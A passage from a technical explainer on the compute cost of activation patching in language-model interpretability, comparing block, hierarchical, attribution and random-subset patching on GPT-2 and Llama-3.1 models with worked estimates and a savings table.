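This total is smallest when $B = \sqrt{N/c}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{cN}$. With 50 important pieces in separate blocks among the 2.6 million, the best block size is about 229 and the total is about 22,900 patches, less than 1% of a full sweep. For 1,024 whole heads, the same formula gives about 450 patches, which saves just over half of the patches in a full sweep.

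The hierarchical version groups blocks into larger blocks and repeatedly splits the ones with large effects. With ten branches at each level, finding 50 pieces among 2.6 million would take at most about 3,500 patches under the same assumptions. But the effects of a helpful head and an opposing head in the same block can cancel, and the search then skips both heads.

These figures assume that the important blocks stand out clearly, so they are closer to best cases than predictions. Kramár and colleagues found attribution patching more efficient than all of these methods. Where they doubt its accuracy, as with whole layers, they suggest trying ordinary patching first. If that takes too many passes, they recommend patching blocks for one prompt pair and random subsets for many pairs.

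When there are many prompt pairs, patching heads one at a time doesn't require trying every head on every pair. Kramár and colleagues first patch each head on one pair, rank the heads by their average effect so far, and measure the top few on all the pairs. They then repeat this with the remaining heads. For 1,024 heads and 100 pairs, each round fully measures about ten heads and takes roughly 2,000 patches. Five rounds would fully measure 50 heads with about 10,000 patches, a tenth of the 102,400 needed to patch every head on every pair. A head with a large effect on only a few pairs may take several rounds to reach the top of the ranking.

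### The cost of screening all heads and verifying 50

Attribution patching followed by 50 exact patches takes 4 + 50 = 54 forward passes per prompt pair, whatever the size of the model. The last row of the table is for 1,024 exact patches instead of 50, because there are many more pieces to choose from.

| Model | Patch everything | Screen and verify | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 54 | 2.7 times |
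| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 54 | 19 times |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 54 | 95 times |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16,128 | 54 | 299 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, by site and token | 2,621,440 | 1,028 | 2,550 times |

If researchers verify a fixed number of heads, the total compute grows in proportion to model size, $P$. But larger models may have more heads that matter. Todd and colleagues used about 2% of the heads in each model to build function vectors. If researchers verify 2% of the heads in every model, the compute for verification grows as $P^{5/3}$, the same rate as the full sweep, but is 50 times smaller.

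The screen uses only 4 of the 54 passes, and any compute added to improve it could instead go toward verifying more heads. GradDrop's extra backward passes on Llama-3.1-8B take as much compute as 64 patches, so a researcher who skipped GradDrop could verify the top 114 heads instead of the top 50 with the same compute.

The second-order correction saves little or no compute in finding head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. It moves the head from 27th place to 12th, so someone patching heads in ranked order would reach it 15 patches sooner. But the correction itself takes about 7 extra forward passes, judging by the measured running times, or as much compute as about 15 patches, judging by Zhang and colleagues' timing on a larger model.

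With 100 prompt pairs, screening and verifying 50 heads on Llama-3.1-8B takes 5,400 forward passes, compared with 102,400 for the full sweep. Spreading the patches unevenly can catch more mistakes, for example by patching the top 200 heads on 10 pairs, then the best 50 of those on the other 90. This checks four times as many heads and takes 6,900 passes including the screen, which is 28% more.

Random-subset patching can then test whether the screen missed any important heads. Leaving out the verified heads should make the sum of squared effects small, so few runs are needed. Suppose each of the other 974 heads in Llama-3.1-8B has an effect of 0.005. On a single prompt pair, 100 runs would give a standard error of about 0.016, so a missed head with an effect of 0.1 would be easy to detect. The full procedure would take 154 forward passes for that pair, less than a sixth of the number needed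 for the full sweep.
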